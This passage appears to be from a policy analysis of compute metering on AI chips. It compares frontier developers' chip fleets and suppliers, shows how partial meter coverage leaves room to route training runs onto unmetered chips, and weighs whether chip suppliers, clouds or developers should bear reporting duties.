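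| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% range) | Main chips | Where it gets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Nvidia | Rents from clouds |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google TPU | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Trainium, TPU, Nvidia | Rents from clouds |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Nvidia, some AMD | Parent company |
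| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Nvidia | Parent company |

Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022. Around three quarters of Google's share is its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, while every other large cloud company relies mostly on Nvidia. TPU production is growing fast. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI counts these as 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier.

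Anthropic has the most varied fleet. Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably drew about half of its power at the end of 2025, and TPUs and Nvidia GPUs drew the rest. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 700,000 of the Trainium2 chips are on one campus in Indiana. Anthropic has since ordered much more of each kind. In April 2026 it arranged to use another 5 gigawatts of next-generation TPUs from 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. A few months earlier, OpenAI had estimated Anthropic's total capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports further deals worth up to $120.5 billion for the use of SpaceX's Nvidia GPUs until 2029. Forkast describes a deal with AMD for 2 gigawatts of its MI450 processors.

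OpenAI rents most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and most of it runs on Nvidia chips. Its contract with Oracle is reportedly worth $300 billion over five years starting in 2027, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Oracle also planned to install 50,000 AMD processors, some of which may serve OpenAI.

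In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled its own chip, Jalapeño, which it designed with Broadcom in nine months. Broadcom has begun shipping it, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Broadcom's chief executive told investors that OpenAI was contractually committed to 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, part of a plan for 10 gigawatts by 2029. OpenAI's whole fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Jalapeño is for inference, which means running a model, so OpenAI will presumably keep training mainly on Nvidia chips. But training now involves a lot of inference too, because in reinforcement learning each of a model's many attempts at a task is inference. If Jalapeño had no meter, OpenAI could do a large part of its reinforcement learning on it and only the rest on metered chips.

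Meta owned about 1.8 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 and nearly half a million of AMD's. Epoch AI estimates, though with uncertainty, that Meta uses roughly half of this fleet to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. Meta made relatively few of its own MTIA chips in 2025, but has agreed with Broadcom to deploy 3 gigawatts of them by the end of 2028. Microsoft also designs chips, but Epoch AI notes that it and Meta produce far fewer than Google and Amazon do.

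xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, trains mainly on Nvidia GPUs and has become a landlord as well. It built Colossus 1, once the largest AI data centre in the world, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user.

### How purchasing decides what a meter covers

No leading AI chip yet contains a meter that outsiders can rely on, so developers have not had to choose between metered and unmetered chips. Their purchases still show how much choice they would have if such meters existed.

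Anthropic would have the most room to avoid a meter fitted to only one supplier's chips. It has built a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which work runs on which chips, across Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia and AMD. Forlini reports that this software helps Anthropic save money and depend less on any one supplier. If only Nvidia's chips had meters, Anthropic could use the same software to run customers' queries on those chips and training on the others, without cancelling an order or buying anything new.

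OpenAI and xAI get most of their chips from Nvidia. They could not switch to other chips quickly, because they would have to find those chips and adapt their training software to them.

A company that designs its own chips can leave the meter out from the start. Google's decision would apply to DeepMind and to outside companies that use TPUs, including Anthropic, unless Google put meters only in the TPUs it supplies to others. Amazon has the same choice with Trainium, OpenAI with Jalapeño and Meta with MTIA. Broadcom works on the TPU, Jalapeño and MTIA, so it could offer all three customers the same metering circuit, but each would decide whether to include it.

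Large orders placed years ahead also let a buyer influence the design. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). That would be too late to request a meter in the chip if developing one takes 18 months to four years, as Ansari estimates. Anthropic's longest TPU order, which covers 2028 to 2031, leaves more time. It may be worth $125 billion to $150 billion, and a supplier would probably listen to a buyer of that size. AMD has even promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside its supply deal.

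Developers could use the same influence to keep a meter out. Anthropic had not filed its cloud contracts with its share prospectus by early November, as Strauss and O'Reilly point out, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the contracts cover measurement. OpenAI's influence over Nvidia is less direct, because the cloud companies it rents from buy most of the chips it uses. But Nvidia has told investors that "one AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, accounts for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud companies.

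### A fleet with meters on half its chips

In an illustrative case, a developer has a fleet equivalent to 1,000,000 H100s. Supplier A's chips account for 500,000 of those H100 equivalents, supplier B's for 350,000 and supplier C's for 150,000. Only A's chips have meters, so nominal coverage is 50 percent.

The developer now plans a frontier run on 200,000 chips. The run would fit on either A's chips, where the meter would record all of it, or B's, where the meter would record none. The metered share of frontier training could therefore be anything from none to all, and an outsider could not estimate it from the 50 percent figure.

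If U is the number of unmetered chips and R the number the run needs, then the smallest share of the run that has to use metered chips is

minimum share = 1 − U/R, or zero if U is larger than R

One more supplier can change this a lot or hardly at all:

| Suppliers with meters | Nominal coverage | Unmetered chips | Share of the run under the meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 500,000 | 0–100% |
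| A and C | 65% | 350,000 | 0–100% |
| A and B | 85% | 150,000 | 25–100% |
| A, B and C | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Persuading C doesn't force any of this run onto metered chips, because B's chips are still enough for it. If B is persuaded instead, at least a quarter of the run has to use metered chips, provided the developer insists on using 200,000 chips at once.

The developer might prefer to accept a longer run. A run that would take 90 days on 200,000 chips needs 18 million chip-days, which C's 150,000 chips could supply in 120 days. Even 67,000 unmetered chips could finish it in about nine months, roughly the longest run that Epoch AI thinks makes economic sense. To prevent that, meters would have to cover more than 93 percent of the fleet. The meters would still slow down a developer that wanted to avoid them, though, and a nine-month run would be a serious handicap in a race.

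A cap on capabilities research would be easier to evade, because most experiments need far fewer chips than a frontier run. Under the 15 percent cap that Dean and Larsen propose, the developer could use 75,000 of A's 500,000 metered chips for capabilities research and appear to comply. If it also used all 500,000 unmetered chips for capabilities research, the true share would be 57.5 percent.

In the developers' actual fleets, a meter on Nvidia chips alone would cover nearly all of OpenAI's and xAI's computing and perhaps four fifths of Meta's. By the estimates for December 2025, that is just over half of the five developers' total (about 3.2 million of 6.1 million H100-equivalents), before counting the Nvidia chips that Google and Anthropic use. But two developers could still do large training runs without a meter. Google could train entirely on TPUs, and Anthropic had Trainium chips worth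 about 540,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two simultaneous runs of 200,000 each.

If Google then added a meter to every TPU, meters would cover the great majority of the total, and Google would have little unmetered capacity left for a training run. Anthropic would have as much unmetered capacity as before until Amazon added meters to its chips too.

A single site could plausibly host a run of this size. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 reached the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in February 2025, and the capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months.

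### What holds buyers back

A developer might struggle to replace its metered chips. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, and in 2025 the shortages were in high-bandwidth memory and in advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Buying computing at short notice is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, which helped turn an operating profit into a loss.

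Metered chips should be easier to sell during a shortage than during a glut. A company that cannot get enough chips of any kind will probably accept a meter if the alternative is to wait a year.

Switching to another chip designer does not avoid the shortage, because TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the leading AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. If buyers moved from Nvidia to TPUs, Google would need more of TSMC's capacity and more memory, and Nvidia has already reserved a lot of both. TSMC could shift capacity to match orders over a few years, so the shortage slows switching more than it prevents it. This concentration could also help a regulator, because shipment records from TSMC and the memory makers would give an independent count of new chips, which compute accounting needs. TSMC cannot, however, add a meter to a design that has none.

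Contracts are the most visible restraint. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion in its amended filing of 10 November, mostly for computing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Three of the contracts have firm minimums, which Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, sets out:

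| Cloud | Minimum spending | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. It can cancel the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft breaches it, although it can drop capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Its minimum payment to Google averages about $16.5 billion a year. If Anthropic left Google to avoid a meter, it would still owe that money and would have to pay for replacement capacity. A meter that raised the cost by 1 percent would add about $165 million a year, so leaving would make sense only if Anthropic thought the other harms of metering were very large.

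Anthropic is committed to spending billions on compute, but many of its customers can cut their use or leave at short notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A company in that position has little money to spare for a second set of chips.

But the contracts do less to stop Anthropic from moving training between chips it already pays for. It has long-term commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, so it will have several kinds of chip for years and could choose where each training run goes without breaking any contract.

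Software is a better restraint on that kind of move. Engineers adapt training code to the memory, links and arithmetic of a particular chip, and code that runs well on one may run slowly or fail on another. Anthropic told investors that its orchestration layer took "years of significant investment" to build. But once a developer has made that investment, each later move costs much less. OpenAI has less experience with chips other than Nvidia's, and a meter on Nvidia's chips would give it another reason to gain that experience.

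Price differences between chips may affect which ones developers choose more than metering would. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI cites, estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44 percent less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, which has a similar peak speed. If metering added 5 percent to the TPU's cost, it would still be 41 percent cheaper. Google could therefore add a meter without losing many cost-conscious buyers, while a meter would make Nvidia's already expensive chips cost even more.

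A chip buyer can benefit from being able to switch suppliers even if it never does. SemiAnalysis argues that TPUs are such good value that a company gains from adopting them even before it turns one on, presumably because other suppliers then offer better terms. A developer could also threaten to switch when bargaining over a meter, and the supplier could not be sure the threat was a bluff.

### Cloud landlords as meter readers

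Cloud companies already keep billing records for whatever chips a customer uses, so the records would still cover a developer that switched from Nvidia chips to Trainium within Amazon's data centres. Regulators would also have few cloud companies to oversee.

A cloud bill is a better record of capacity than of use. When a developer reserves chips for years and owes a minimum whether or not it uses them, its payments show how much computing it could have done. An auditor would still need more detailed logs from the cloud provider and the developer to find out what the chips did. But the bill would give the total available chip-hours, which is the starting point for compute accounting.

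Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic and buy its models, but they also sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the three companies may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs that "could inform their competitive strategies", and that they could put their own computing needs first.

The objection that metering would expose confidential information is weaker for rented chips. If Google already knows how many TPUs Anthropic rents and when it uses them, letting an auditor read the same records in confidence would reveal very little more. Anthropic might reasonably trust an auditor more than it trusts Google. It would have a stronger case against letting each provider see its total across all providers, since none of them has that figure now.

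Cloud companies might also misreport how much computing a developer uses. A cloud company could overstate the figure to bring a rival under stricter rules, or understate it to protect a customer that owes it more than $100 billion. An auditor should compare the cloud company's figure with the developer's. The two companies could then deceive the auditor only by agreeing on a false figure, which is less likely when they compete.

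Anthropic is trying to depend less on these companies. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will lease computing equipment for data centres that outside partners set up and run. Strauss and O'Reilly put Anthropic's five-year equipment leases with Broadcom at $161 billion. These partners will know how much power they supply, but they may keep poorer records of chip use than Amazon does. As Anthropic moves more of its computing to these data centres, an auditor will have to rely more on Anthropic's own logs.

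The owner of the chips may also be a company that does no AI work. In one arrangement that Forkast describes, a company created to finance the purchase buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Epoch AI identifies about $35 billion of debt for such TPU systems, and Broadcom would, under certain conditions, support much of it if Anthropic stopped paying. A rule requiring the legal owner to report on training would then apply to a company that exists to hold chips and repay lenders.

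Investors want some of the same information. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic's filing does not show how much of its contracted capacity suppliers have delivered or how much is in use. They want AI companies to report standard operating figures, much as oil and gas producers have to report what they pump. These figures would give an auditor a published total to check against, though they would not separate research from serving customers.

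### Chips from Huawei

Meters in American chips would not cover Chinese developers that switch to Huawei's Ascend chips, and American export controls encourage that switch. Only the Chinese government could require Huawei to include a meter. For now, Ascend capacity is small compared with the largest American clusters. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A smaller cluster can still finish a large training run if its owner is willing to wait.

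### Whom to regulate

A government could place the duty to meter on one chip supplier, on all suppliers or on developers. A rule for Nvidia alone would be the simplest to administer, since officials would deal with one company and one family of products. It would also be the easiest to avoid, and it would penalise the developers that depend most on Nvidia. OpenAI would have to accept a meter while Google trained on TPUs without one, so OpenAI would get little of the assurance about its rivals that would make metering worthwhile.

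A rule that applied only to AI chips that are sold might not close that gap, because it could leave out two of the three main chip families. Google does not sell the TPUs on which DeepMind trains, and Amazon rents out its Trainium chips. The Chip Security Act is further limited to chips outside the United States. To reach frontier training, a rule would have to apply to every chip that a company puts into service in the United States, whoever designed it.

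Chips already in use would have no built-in meter, but their share of a growing fleet would shrink fairly quickly. OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If a fleet kept growing at that rate and every new chip had a meter, the old chips would make up at most 25 percent of it after a year and about 6 percent after two. In the example above, 6 percent of the fleet would not quite be enough to finish the run in nine months. If the fleet grew more slowly, a developer could hide work on the old chips for longer.

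A rule for all chips would also meter much computing that doesn't need monitoring for this purpose. It would cover the half of Meta's chips that run software for recommending videos. Universities, hospitals and small companies would pay part of the cost and have reason to worry about privacy.

The remaining option is to require each frontier developer to account for all of its computing, whatever chips it uses and whoever owns them. OpenAI would report Jalapeño along with its Nvidia chips, and Anthropic would report Colossus 1 even though SpaceX owns it. The rule could start with chips already installed, because job logs, cloud records and audits don't need new hardware.

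For frontier training this seems clearly the best of the three. The EU's reporting rules and the disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose both work this way. The main drawback is that the developer supplies the figures, so someone has to check that it has declared every chip. Auditors could do much of this checking with suppliers' delivery records and cloud bills. Meters in some of the chips would also help, even if they covered only half the fleet, because auditors could use them to check the accuracy of the developer's logs.

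The government would also have to decide which companies to cover. By Epoch AI's median estimates, a threshold of 500,000 H100-equivalents would have included all five American developers at the end of 2025. But the threshold would need to rise as fleets grow, and it could miss a company that gets unusually good results from fewer chips. Epoch AI counts some developers with less computing power, such as the leading Chinese companies, as frontier developers if their models are competitive. A second test based on the size of a single training run would catch some of these companies. Suppliers and cloud companies could help find the rest by reporting any customer whose total came close to the threshold, without reporting on smaller customers.
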